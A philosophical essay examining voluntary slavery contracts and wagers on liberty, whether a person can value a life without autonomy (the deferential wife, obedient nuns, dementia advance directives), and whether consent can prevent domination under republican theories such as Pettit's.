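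Kershnar suggests a practical use for the contract. An offender agrees to become a slave, and in return the state or the victim's representative gives up its claim to punish him harshly. Locke had allowed something similar, holding that someone entitled to kill a man who deserved death did him no injury by putting him to work instead. If the original punishment would have been just, the offer gives the offender an extra option, and he may be better off for having it. But the state could offer him a fixed term of work and leave him able to complain of ill-treatment, without making him anyone's slave. The more the state relies on the threat of something terrible, the weaker his signature is as evidence that he consented freely.

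### Refusing to enforce the contract

Joel Feinberg wanted to avoid both Nozick's conclusion and Mill's apparent paternalism. He believed the state should never use the criminal law to protect people from their own voluntary choices. But he thought a choice had to be voluntary enough to be exempt from interference, and that the greater and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice had to be.

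In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg applied this idea to slavery. Someone who asks to become a slave is very likely to be ill, deceived or under pressure. The elaborate tests needed to find the few who weren't would be expensive and sometimes wrong, so the state may refuse to recognise any slavery contracts. The aim is to protect people who aren't really choosing slavery, and the rare genuine volunteer loses out only as a side effect.

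American history suggests that Feinberg was right to be suspicious. Ellerman notes that in the decade before the Civil War at least six states passed laws allowing free black people to become slaves voluntarily. In 1859 Arkansas also ordered its free black residents to leave the state. A free man with an enslaved wife might then have chosen a master so he could stay near her, and a clerk could have recorded the choice as voluntary.

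Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, objects to this way of arguing, using the example of a law that requires people to wear bright red clothing in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg defends such laws without paternalism by pointing out that some walkers won't know the danger, that injured people cost the taxpayer money, and that a hunter who shoots someone by accident will suffer too. Arneson removes these reasons by supposing that everybody knows the danger, the walkers have insurance, and the hunters would feel no regret. He still thinks the law is good, so its real purpose must have been to protect reckless people from themselves.

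Suppose likewise that a cheap and infallible test shows that Ned understands what he is doing, nobody has pressured him, and his decision affects no one else. Feinberg's reasons for refusing to recognise the contract then no longer apply. On Arneson's reading of Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty, a person may give up his future freedom, and even the sovereignty itself. If we still think the constables should leave Ned alone, we think so for a reason other than Feinberg's.

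Arneson concludes that paternalism is sometimes right. He adds that some people are much better at making choices than others, through no merit of their own, and that a ban on paternalism mostly benefits those who choose well. This matters for slavery contracts, since people who choose well will seldom sign them.

But a state can refuse to enforce a contract without forbidding it. Ned can then still serve the landowner until he dies, as long as he remains willing. The state only refuses to help the landowner use force against him if he says no, and it can do that without believing that it knows Ned's good better than he does. Refusing enforcement is a better way to get what Feinberg wanted, because it still works when Ned passes the test.

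Courts regularly force people to keep agreements, as when a bailiff seizes a debtor's car over his objection. Dougherty's test for binding contracts, which compares what each party would lose, helps to distinguish this from enforcing Ned's agreement. The debtor loses a car, and the creditor would otherwise lose money. Ned would lose nearly every decision he could make for the rest of his life, while the landowner would otherwise lose a carpenter, for which Ned could owe him compensation. As Knight complained, refusing to enforce the agreement does deprive Ned of the price he could have got for a binding promise, but he can recover from that loss much more easily than from being a slave.

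### The last throw

In the *Germania*, written around AD 98, the Roman historian Tacitus reports with surprise that the Germans played dice sober and as a serious business. A man who had lost everything else would stake his liberty on a last throw. If he lost, he went into voluntary servitude and let the winner tie him up and sell him, even if he was the younger and stronger of the two. Tacitus thought this perverse and says that the Germans called it keeping faith. He probably never visited Germany, and he liked to use its inhabitants to make points about Rome, so his account is better treated as an example than as evidence of what the Germans did.

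A wager seems to differ from a sale in two ways that might make it binding. The gambler accepts only a risk of slavery, and he gets something in return. If he has an even chance of winning a farm worth two hundred cattle, that chance is worth a hundred cattle on average. He has it while he is still free, so Rousseau can't object that it belongs to the gambler's master.

Neither difference helps the winner much. Suppose courts refused to enforce sales of oneself but did enforce wagers. The landowner could then offer Ned £50,000 to roll two dice and become his slave unless he rolls a double six. Ned would have one chance in thirty-six of escaping. It would be bizarre if that small chance made his slavery binding when an outright sale would have been void.

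A man who stakes his liberty on a dice game agrees that his opponent may enslave him if he loses, whereas the man in the dangerous street only foresaw a mugging. The wager is a conditional sale, and losing meets the condition. Whether it binds the loser depends on whether his liberty was something he could stake.

Even so, the throw itself may have been permissible. Someone who stakes his neighbour's horse can roll the dice, but if he loses, the winner doesn't get the horse. Similarly, Locke's and Ellerman's arguments show at most that the winner acquires no slave. Sneddon's argument about status has the same limit, since a roll of the dice changes the loser's capacities no more than a signature does. Mill's objection to being free not to be free applies less strongly to the throw than to a sale, because half the people who throw keep their freedom and can do more with it.

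Dworkin's principle applies to the throw. Seat belts protect drivers against a chance of losing their future choices, so the state could use the same reasoning to ban wagers on liberty. Feinberg would ask whether the choice was voluntary enough. The Germans were sober, but a man who has just gambled away his house may not be thinking clearly, and he is risking something very hard to get back. Arneson could object even if the man was thinking clearly. He believes that people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, for themselves or for others, and that this duty can justify coercing someone who fails in it badly enough. His example is a young man who wants to kill himself because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted. A man who stakes his freedom for the thrill is fairly similar, though a ruined man who sees no other way to recover his farm has a better excuse. If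 he has no family to support, he probably wrongs nobody by throwing. His opponent is more to blame, because he is proposing to own another man.

Does the loser have a duty to submit? The Germans' talk of keeping faith has something to it. He would have kept the farm if he had won, and it is unfair to collect one's winnings and then refuse to pay one's losses. But he may owe something without owing what he promised. A man who breaks off an engagement may have to apologise and pay for the cancelled wedding, though nobody thinks he has to go through with the marriage. The loser likewise probably owes his opponent compensation, which he could pay out of his wages from a job he is free to leave. He may also choose to serve the winner, and while he does so willingly Mill has no complaint about it. (Whether he could come to value such a life is another matter.)

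Even if the loser did have a duty to submit, the winner wouldn't automatically have a right to hold him. Gambling law shows how a duty can exist without a right to enforce it. From 1845 until 2007, many kinds of betting were legal in England, and plenty of people thought an honourable man should pay his losses, but the courts would not make him pay.

The winner's case is even weaker when the debt is a person. If the loser wants to leave, the winner has to restrain a man who now refuses, and Sun would say that no earlier agreement about his body can permit that. Mill's argument from evidence is also stronger against the wager than against the sale, because Ned's signature was some evidence that he thought he could endure slavery, while the gambler's throw shows only that he liked the odds and hoped to win. For Nozick and Kershnar, by contrast, a wager should bind if a sale does, as long as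 the dice were fair and the players competent. They would then have to defend restraining the loser by force as well as the wager itself.

According to Tacitus, the winners sold these slaves to traders to rid themselves of the shame of having won. The sale couldn't have given a buyer a better claim than the winner had, since the buyer had risked nothing in the wager and the loser had promised him nothing. If the winner had no right to hold the loser, he had no right to sell him either, and the loser was still free to leave.

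## Whether a person can value a life without autonomy

Tacitus's gamblers hoped to keep their liberty, but some people seem to want to lose theirs. Nuns vow obedience, recruits sign up for years of taking orders, and a few of them say they like this best about the life. Agnes would refuse a guaranteed loss of autonomy because she thinks being stuck without it is far worse than her present life. If other people can sensibly prefer a life without autonomy to the lives they have now, it could make sense for them to accept the loss itself, and not just the risk of it.

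A heavy drinker may enter a clinic that takes away his phone, wallet and shoes because he expects to come out able to run his own life. He values the loss of control as a means, and would take a pill instead if it worked as well. Someone values such a state for itself if she would want it even when she could get its benefits another way. Some cases fall in between, such as the soldier Garnett (2023) describes in *Ghost-Written Lives*, who has always dreamt of serving her country and for whom military discipline is part of the life she wanted. A person may also be content in a condition he never valued, like a man who fights his family over moving into a care home but is happy there a few months later.

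It also matters when the person makes the judgement. Before losing her autonomy, she has her full powers of judgement but no experience of living without it, and afterwards she has the experience but may have lost some of those powers. *The Abnegated Self* describes a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had no sense of a past or a future. Sacks thought that the man had lost part of himself and could not know it, whereas someone who loses a leg can see that it is gone.

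### Choosing to obey

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin argued that an autonomous person could choose almost any life, and that someone who wants the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. By then he identified autonomy with a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or try to change them. As long as nobody has manipulated that reflection, the person is autonomous whatever they conclude. Philosophers call this a procedural view because it concerns how people choose rather than what they choose.

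According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, many feminists like procedural views because they allow for different ways of living, including religious and family lives that involve much dependence. These views also distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself well. Marilyn Friedman, for example, considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. The woman may know that staying threatens her future autonomy but care more about other things. Friedman thinks her choice can be autonomous if it reflects her deepest commitments, though less so than the choice of someone who rejects subservience.

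Marina Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, argued against theories that define autonomy only by what goes on inside a person's head. Her examples include a man who chooses to become a slave and a monk who hands the running of his life to his order. She thinks neither man governs himself, however freely he chose, if other people now have the power to decide how he lives. In a later example, a woman she calls "Taliban Woman" can't earn a living, travel without a male relative's permission or keep custody of her children. Oshana holds that this woman lacks autonomy even if she wholeheartedly approves of these rules. A newly released prisoner, however, can be autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison, because nobody is now directing his life.

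Critics think this is disrespectful to women who have considered and accepted their circumstances. They also suspect that Oshana has built an egalitarian ideal into the meaning of "autonomy". But saying that a woman lacks control over her life doesn't imply that she chose badly. Oshana herself holds that other considerations can outweigh our commitment to autonomy.

The disagreement affects what counts as valuing a life without autonomy. On Dworkin's view, a monk who keeps reflecting and choosing to obey still has his autonomy, so his life isn't an example. On Oshana's view, his life may well lack autonomy, and he may also be right to prefer it. Catriona Mackenzie has suggested that the rival theories describe separate dimensions of autonomy, such as having real opportunities to direct one's life and having the skills to do so. This fits the monk well, since he could have all the skills and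 few of the opportunities.

### The deferential wife

The best-known example of someone who seems to value subordination for itself comes from Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (1973). Hill describes a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She doesn't defer to him in exchange for his giving way on other matters. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

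Hill was puzzled by the deferential wife because she seems morally defective, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else appears to have a right to complain. His answer was that she fails to respect herself as her husband's moral equal. She might be generous if she understood that her wishes had as strong a claim as his and then chose to give way, but she doesn't think they do.

Friedman offered a different diagnosis in *Moral Integrity and the Deferential Wife* (1985). A wife who adopts her husband's values wholesale stops checking them, and may end up helping him do wrong. Baron (1985), in *Servility, critical deference and the deferential wife*, considered a wife who defers but keeps her critical judgement. She might refuse to help her husband cheat a tenant and still give way whenever only her own interests were at stake. She would keep her integrity, so if something is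 still wrong with her deference, Hill's explanation is more likely than Friedman's to account for it.

Neither diagnosis settles whether she governs herself, and Garnett argues that the usual theories of autonomy have difficulty settling it too. If autonomy is rule by a person's true self, her deference may be as deep and as much her own as anything else about her. If autonomy instead requires correct values, the theory no longer seems to be about self-government, because a person can govern herself badly, as a country can.

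Garnett looks instead at the wife's relation to her husband. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat another person's wanting something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about. A robber's victim has such a reason, since she would hand over her ring, or stand on one leg if the robber demanded that instead. The wife treats her husband's wishes the same way, though nobody is threatening her.

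Following an expert's advice is different from obeying her. Suppose your doctor tells you to take one medicine, and you then read on her screen that she has a grudge against you and believes another medicine would cure you. If you trust her expertise, you take the other medicine, because you were relying on her judgement, not her wishes. Loving someone is also different from obeying them. A daughter who loves her elderly father may refuse to let him move in with her if he would be better off in a care home, whereas an obedient daughter lets him move in because he wants to.

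Garnett concludes that the wife chose her way of life autonomously but that the life itself is less autonomous. He compares her to a novelist who decides to use somebody else's plot. The novelist makes that decision herself, but she is less fully the author of the book than if she had devised the plot. This account is more convincing than saying that the wife's happiness must be false or her choice not really hers. Garnett accepts that she still has more control than the robber's victim, since she could set aside her husband's wishes tomorrow if she chose to.

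Andrea Westlund (2011) draws the line in a different place. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, she argues that a person governs herself if she holds herself answerable for the commitments she acts on. Suppose a friend asks the wife why she gave up her job. If the wife thinks the question is for her husband, and that she need only pass it on, her deference is what Westlund calls deep, and it undermines her autonomy. If she takes the question as addressed to her and feels she owes a reply, she may be autonomous, however traditional her marriage.

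Westlund asks a person to be willing to have her commitments challenged, with some humility about whether they can survive it, but her reply doesn't have to be a good one. Skill in argument isn't enough, because a deeply deferential person may be able to construct arguments without thinking that she owes anyone an answer. Confidence isn't enough either, because Westlund thinks someone too sure of his values to consider that he might be wrong is in the grip of them.

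Critics reply that people can absorb oppressive beliefs so thoroughly that they defend them fluently. Westlund accepts that some of these people will count as autonomous, but says that a person nobody has challenged still differs importantly from a person nobody could challenge. Her test is a good way to find out whether someone is closed-minded, but it isn't designed to find out whether they are free to leave their situation.

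### Three obedient women

Bridget is a novice in a convent. The prioress decides when she gets up, what work she does and how often she writes to her brother, but she can leave any day, and her old flat is still empty. Monica belongs to a stricter order on an island. When she joined, she gave the order all her money and asked it never to let her leave, and the order controls the only boat. Paula lives at home and has taken a drug that makes her permanently obedient to her cousin, and content to be so. All three wanted this, and nobody pressured them. Bridget has stopped exercising much of her autonomy, Monica has also lost the options she would need to exercise it, and Paula has lost at least part of her capacity for it.

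Gerald Dworkin would count Bridget as autonomous if she has thought about her obedience, still accepts it and could change her mind. Oshana would look at how much practical control she has. The prioress runs her days, but Bridget can end the prioress's authority by leaving, and she has somewhere to go, so she keeps a good deal of control over her life as a whole. She passes Westlund's test if she tries to answer when her brother asks why she lets a stranger decide how often she writes to him.

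Garnett thinks Bridget's reasons for obeying matter more than her timetable. If she obeys because she wants a life of prayer and believes the convent's rule makes one possible, she isn't treating the prioress's wishes as reasons in themselves. He gives the example of a woman who only seems to defer to her rich, conservative husband. She chose him because he wanted the life she had already planned, and if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would find another husband. Bridget might likewise leave if the prioress turned the convent into a hotel. But if she would make the beds and carry the luggage just because the prioress wanted it, she is like the deferential wife.

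Monica could have exactly the same thoughts as Bridget, and Dworkin and Westlund would then have to say the same about her mind. She reflects, she accepts her life, and she answers her brother's letters thoughtfully. On Oshana's view she nevertheless stopped being autonomous when the order took control of the boat, even if she never wants to use it. This sounds harsh after thirty happy years, but it accounts for a fact that the other views leave out, which is that Monica can live as she wants only as long as she doesn't want to leave. If she woke up one morning wanting to go home, she would be a prisoner, even if she reasoned just as she had before.

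The procedural view can partly accept this. Once Monica wants to leave and can't, she no longer lives as she reflectively chooses. Until then, defenders of the view can say that she lacks liberty but still has autonomy. However, losing one's options is also a way of losing autonomy, and Monica can value the result. She may think that a promise she could break would be worth less to God, and so value having no boat.

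Whether Paula stays autonomous depends on how the drug works. It might leave her able to reflect on her obedience and give it up, but make her very unlikely to want to. She could then be autonomous on Dworkin's view, and also by a test of how she came by her desires, because she knowingly arranged the process herself. But she wouldn't be permanently obedient, since she could still stop. To guarantee that she obeys for life, the drug would have to remove her ability to have doubts or to act on them. She would then lack autonomy on Dworkin's later view, because she could no longer revise her desires.

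Paula would also fail Westlund's test, even if she could recite an excellent defence of obedience, because no challenge could lead her to rethink it. Oshana would also say Paula lacks autonomy, because the cousin now makes the decisions that matter in her life. If he died and she obeyed nobody else, she would be a little like the released prisoner, free of outside control but still wanting it. But Oshana also requires some competence in reasoning, so the cousin's death might not be enough to make her autonomous.

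On Garnett's view, Paula loses something that the deferential wife keeps. The wife's choices remain partly her own because she could set her husband's wishes aside. Paula had that sort of control when she swallowed the drug, and she hasn't had it since. So the freedom with which she chose her condition belongs to one afternoon. (Whether her cousin also dominates her depends on what, if anything, checks his power.)

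### Whether contentment is evidence

Monica and Paula are both happy. It would be arrogant to ignore this, but happiness can have causes that have little to do with whether a life is worth having. The political theorist Jon Elster described adaptive preference formation, in which a person unconsciously turns against what she can't have, to avoid the discomfort of still wanting it. He illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Martha Nussbaum gives the more serious example of Vasanti, a poor woman in India who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot.

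It doesn't follow that adapted preferences are worthless. Friedman and Serene Khader both think such preferences can be compatible with autonomy, and it would be odd to tell a man who has learnt to enjoy life in a wheelchair that he is mistaken. Elster's account also doesn't cover everyone whose preferences fit their situation suspiciously well. Paula decided to change what she wanted and took a drug to do it, so she didn't adapt unconsciously.

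A more general way to assess contentment is to ask how likely it would have been if the life were bad. Suppose we think at first that a woman's life is as likely to be good for her as bad. If nine in ten women with good lives are content, and three in ten with bad ones, then learning that she is content raises the probability that her life is good to

0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

That might be roughly Bridget's position, because novices who hate the convent tend to notice and go home. People who can't leave have more reason to accept their situation. If seven in ten of them would be content even with a bad life, the probability rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. The drug makes everyone content, so Paula's contentment is no evidence about whether she chose well, and the probability stays at one half.

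All this assumes that a life can be bad for someone who is content with it. A hedonist thinks that only the quality of our experience matters. On that view, contentment is all or most of a good life, not just evidence of one, so Paula would have done very well.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the standard objection to hedonism. Neuroscientists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, without ever knowing that it isn't real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because he thought we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as to have those experiences. He then imagined a machine that would transform us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and still thought something would be missing. He was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives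 for us.

Later studies suggest that people refuse partly for other reasons. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine and could either stay or return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, 46% chose to stay. If their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% did. If they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half still chose to stay, apparently because they were attached to the life they knew.

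Dan Weijers found in 2014 that a large majority of his respondents refused Nozick's original offer, but many of them gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as the danger that the machine would break down. When he asked about a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine, opinion was almost evenly divided. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to enter the machine, so some of the resistance may be to the physical apparatus.

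These results weaken Nozick's argument without rescuing hedonism, because many people still chose reality when the machine promised them a life they already found pleasant. Attachment to a familiar life may explain part of Monica's satisfaction after thirty years on the island, as well as part of our horror at the idea of joining her. Someone could also refuse the machine without caring much about autonomy. If the machine takes away only contact with reality, Paula hasn't lost what it takes away, because her cousin and the meals she cooks for him are real.

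### Margo

The conflict between earlier and later valuations is real for people who have lost the capacity to judge their lives. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he visited regularly. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump from day to day, painted much the same picture repeatedly, and enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

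In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (no relation to Gerald) imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and Dworkin asked whether her doctors should follow the document.

Dworkin distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things such as a sandwich or a warm bath. Critical interests are interests in living in a way that one judges to be good, for example by raising one's children well or finishing one's work. Margo can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, but Dworkin thought that it could still go better or worse by the standards she used to hold. He concluded that respect for her autonomy requires the doctors to follow the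 document. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but held that doing so would violate her autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that healthy people usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and can't revise their instructions when they find out. She also argued that policy shouldn't be built around people who try to give their lives an overall shape, because many people take life as it comes. Margo may also have changed so much, in her view, that the earlier woman's concerns are no longer hers in any way that matters. Dresser thought the doctors should look after Margo as she is now, because she enjoys her life and would lose it if they followed her earlier instructions.

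Dresser seems to be right about the antibiotics. Dworkin explains well what Margo's earlier self might regret, but has more trouble explaining why a happy woman should die of a curable illness to avoid a regret that nobody now feels. His appeal to critical interests is more persuasive when following the earlier wishes would take little away from the patient, as when a lifelong vegetarian with dementia would enjoy a bean stew as much as a beef one.

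A further possibility is that the patient hasn't lost the capacity to value things. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with Alzheimer's disease lose their grasp of their lives as a whole while still thinking that some things are important and not merely pleasant. A man who can't remember his career may still think it would be shameful to be rude to a nurse. If so, his present judgement deserves some of the respect that Dworkin reserved for the earlier one. (Parfit's nobleman was a simpler case, since both the young man and the old one could reason perfectly well.)

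Paula's earlier and later selves agree, unlike Margo's. She wanted to be obedient and is now content to be. Dworkin could therefore defend leaving her alone by pointing to her earlier values, and someone who shared Dresser's concern for the present patient could point to her happiness.

But suppose that the cousin had slipped the drug into Paula's tea. She would be just as happy, and if we considered only her present welfare, we would leave her as she was. Surely we ought to give her an antidote if we had one. This may seem to support Dworkin, because Paula never wanted to be obedient. But the antidote would also restore her ability to judge for herself, which withholding antibiotics from Margo can't do. When that ability can be restored, we don't have to choose permanently between a person's old opinion and her present mood.

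Asking Paula whether she would like the antidote would be useless, because she'd say whatever her cousin had told her to say. But if the drug could wear off for a week, she could look back on her obedience with both experience of the life and the judgement to assess it, which she never had together before. If she then took the drug again, that would be much better evidence that a person can value such a life than her contentment while drugged. Bridget can make a similar assessment whenever she goes home for Christmas, but Monica and a permanently drugged Paula have given up the chance.

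### Incoherence, imprudence and self-respect

One could argue that nobody can value the loss of her own autonomy. To value something is to judge for oneself that it is good, so a person who values losing her judgement relies on the judgement she wants to lose. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (Walsh, 2023) discusses the closely related paradox of the willing slave, who chooses not to choose.

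But people can use a capacity in deciding to lose it. You have to be awake to decide to go to sleep, and a parliament can vote to dissolve itself. Paula would contradict herself if she wanted both to decide and not to decide the same matter for herself at the same time, but she wants to decide today and obey from tomorrow. Walsh also thinks that autonomy is easier to reconcile with deference if we treat it as something that happens over time.

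A person can coherently want her present will to be frustrated. In *Do You Mind Violating My Will?*, Israel (2024) imagines Peter, who believes that eating meat is wrong but always gives in to temptation. He goes to meat festivals and lets himself get to the point of eating a steak, having asked his friend Mary to stop him so that he learns to bear the frustration. Peter seems to lack autonomy on the theory that autonomous people must endorse the desire that moves them, because he wants that desire to be thwarted. Israel argues that Peter is still autonomous, since the frustration serves his moral commitments. Unlike Paula, Peter wants to govern himself better in future, but his case shows that wanting to lose a struggle with someone else can be coherent.

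Some related desires are incoherent. Two people can't each defer completely to the other. If the wife wants only whatever her husband wants, and he wants only whatever she wants, neither can form a wish for the other to follow. Paula would also be confused if she looked forward to judging, on mature reflection, that she had been right to give up her capacity for it. She can value her future condition now and enjoy it later, but if the drug is strong enough, she can't later judge it worthwhile.

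Garnett argues that someone who wants to be subject to the will of another person can't have a fully self-authored life, whether or not she gets her wish. If she does, the other person directs her life. If she doesn't, she has to make her own way when she doesn't want to, so she isn't living as she wants. This is a reason not to raise children to be deferential, but it doesn't make the desire incoherent, any more than being bad for one's social life makes the desire to be a hermit incoherent. Garnett also allows that some deferential lives may be better overall than some independent ones.

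Imprudence is a more common fault. Monica's life may suit her perfectly as long as neither she nor the order changes, but a new prioress could ruin it. Paula has even less protection, because she wouldn't object if her cousin began to treat her badly. Bridget can have most of what Monica and Paula value and still go home if it turns out badly. Monica could reply that she doesn't want a convent she can leave. She would then be taking a large risk for something she cares about, as people do when they marry or climb mountains, and she could misjudge the odds without being mistaken about what is worth having.

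A person might be coherent and prudent and still fail to respect herself. Suppose the deferential wife's husband is and always will be kind, and she would be less happy on her own. Hill would still object if she obeyed because she thought her interests counted for less than his. Bridget needn't think her interests count for less than the prioress's. The prioress also has to get up at five, and both may believe they are equals with different jobs.

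Westlund is more cautious about inferring self-respect from a person's beliefs. She notes that a proud wife may lack self-worth in one sense, because she puts her interests second, and have plenty of it in another, because she thinks she has an important role and fills it well. Westlund also considers being ready to answer for oneself a form of self-respect. This usefully corrects the idea that every obedient person must despise herself, but it doesn't answer Hill's complaint. A woman could answer every question put to her, listen carefully to the objections, and still govern herself by the false belief that she matters less than her husband.

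A friend could think her belief false, and try to talk her out of it, without blaming her for acquiring it. This holds even if *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) is right to reject two well-known arguments for excusing servile people because of the circumstances that shaped them.

The same difference could arise between two people who signed Agnes's document. One might hand everything to Colin because she finds money tedious and would rather be out surveying the salt marsh. Another might do it because she thinks an old woman's wishes no longer matter much. The second woman's reason would be flawed even if Colin gave everything back as soon as she asked.

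## Whether domination can be consensual

Now suppose Colin would refuse to give anything back. Agnes is eighty, he controls her money and opens her post, and nobody can stop him doing as he likes. So far he has behaved perfectly. She agreed to the arrangement and is still glad of it. Like the slave with the kind master, Agnes depends on someone who could mistreat her at any moment, but unlike the slave, she chose that person.

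Whether her choice matters depends on what makes power dominating, and the theorists disagree about that.

### What makes power dominating

Pettit defines domination in terms of the power to interfere with someone more or less at will, so even an ordinary employer may dominate his staff. In one of Pettit's examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak only because the employer is willing. Pettit objects most to such power when it threatens the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to run their own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

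The worker took the job voluntarily, but her consent doesn't stop the employer from firing her. On Pettit's account, consent makes a difference only if it is a means of control. Andrea's consent gave her control because Bob held the keys to her alcohol cupboard on instructions that she could cancel with a day's notice. Agnes's consent also gave her control, until she could no longer cancel her instructions.

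Frank Lovett, another republican, pays more attention to how hard it is to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2010 theory holds that a person is dominated when she depends on a relationship, the other party has more power in it, and no effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably constrain that power. Someone who can easily find an equally good job probably doesn't depend on her boss enough for him to dominate her. To illustrate the condition about rules, Lovett imagined a group that governs everyone else for its own benefit. The others can't overthrow it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. Lovett thought this would reduce the domination, although the privileges would remain. He was even willing to say that apartheid might have ceased to be domination, though not oppression, if officials had strictly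 followed explicit rules. This is hard to believe, because apartheid's victims had no say in the rules.

For Lovett, the contents of an agreement matter more than the fact that it was made. A woman who sells her flat to enter an arrangement makes it harder for herself to leave. But if the agreement limits what the other party may do, and a court will enforce it, she has also reduced his discretion, whereas a promise to obey him in everything would set no such limit.

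Christopher McCammon thinks a mere capacity to interfere is too common to be what we object to in slavery and tyranny. In *Re[Public]an Reasons*, he argues that domination requires "impositional" power, which is enough power to make refusing to cooperate worse for someone than cooperating, across a wide range of things that cooperation might involve. The dominator must also use this power in "deliberative isolation", guided only by his own sense of what is best. Rules can reduce this isolation. If a new law lets a bully put his neighbour in the stocks but forbids him to whip the man, the bully's own opinion no longer determines everything he may do to him.

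Consenting doesn't make it easier to refuse later, so it leaves impositional power unchanged. It doesn't necessarily end the isolation either. The powerful party must have heard the other's views when she agreed, but if Colin only has to remember what Agnes wanted at sixty-eight, he can decide everything after that on his own.

Dorothea Gädeke argues that whether a mugger dominates his victim depends on their standing in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. He has the slaveholder at his mercy for a few minutes, but law and custom still treat him as property. In Gädeke's view, he has only an opportunity to interfere, and he remains the dominated party. Pettit, by contrast, thinks a mugger can dominate someone who is generally much more powerful.

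On Gädeke's view, two people can't create or abolish that kind of standing by a private agreement. A bride under coverture may have been happy with her husband, but the law had put husbands over wives before she met him. It also seems to follow that, if society treats two people as equals, one could agree to obey the other completely without being dominated.

Michael Thompson goes further and argues that acceptance is part of the problem, because domination shapes people's reasoning so that they see the power over them as legitimate. This surely happens, but if agreement always counted as a symptom of domination, nobody could show that she had simply made a choice. As Paula's drug showed, contentment under power is weak evidence that someone freely accepted it, and it is also weak evidence that domination shaped her reasoning.

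### What agreeing might change

There are three positions on what consent does. Consent might prevent domination, so that a person who agrees to another's power isn't dominated by it. It might leave the domination in place but remove or weaken her complaint about it. Or it might do neither, because what matters is who controls the power now.

If we define domination morally, as the power to wrong someone with impunity, Colin can dominate Agnes even though she has consented to his selling her shares. The idea that consent prevents domination is most tempting on this definition, because selling her shares would normally wrong her but doesn't if she has consented. But her consent covers only what she has permitted. He could still wrong her by selling something she never put in his hands, or by carrying on selling after she has told him to stop. If nobody would prevent or punish this, he has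 the power to wrong her with impunity all along, even while she is content.

Colin's will can be alien to Agnes even though she chose to live under it, because choosing who gives the orders is different from giving them. Pettit rejects as spurious the parallel idea that citizens somehow identify with their state and so are really commanding themselves.

Consent more plausibly affects the complaint. A patient under anaesthetic is entirely in the surgeon's power, but he would be silly to complain about this afterwards, because he agreed to it. Agnes may likewise have given up any complaint that Colin manages her money, but she can still complain that he keeps it when she wants it back.

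Pettit points out that the right person or body to complain to about domination may be a bystander who could put things right, usually the state, rather than the dominating party, and that the situation may be nobody's fault. Agnes's signature can hardly release her government from whatever duty it has to give old people a way out of such arrangements.

### Pettit's case for control

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit judged a power by whether people can effectively contest it, not by whether they once consented to it. He wrote there that what makes an act arbitrary is "the controls—or more precisely the lack of controls—under which it materializes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). An agreement made years ago is not such a control unless someone can still use it to check the power.

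He has since given reasons that concern states. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) considers a dictator who gives his people just and efficient laws. They enjoy their liberties only as long as the dictator is willing, so Pettit regards them as lucky slaves, but still slaves. The American colonists were in this position in 1766. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after they protested, but it also declared that it had full power to make laws binding them. The declaration infuriated many of them, because the repeal had been a favour that Parliament could withdraw.

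A virtuous ruler is more reliable than a merely benevolent one, who may be kind only because he wants historians to admire him. But unless he is hard-wired to be virtuous, he may become corrupt or give in to temptation, and his people still depend on his will.

Pettit makes these arguments about kindness and virtue, but they apply equally to a ruler whom everyone has agreed to obey, since the agreement doesn't stop him from changing. If so, consent isn't enough to prevent domination. Pettit doesn't think consent is necessary either. He thinks a state is legitimate only if its citizens share equally in controlling what it does, but they don't each have to consent to it.

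Nobody today can choose to live without a state, and Pettit attributes this to history rather than to the power of any particular government. A government can still let its people leave, treat like cases alike, and answer to elections, courts and protesters. He suggests a "tough-luck test" for whether this is enough. If officials decide to build a prison behind someone's house, she should have good reason to think she was just unlucky, and that the decision didn't depend on anybody's hostility towards her.

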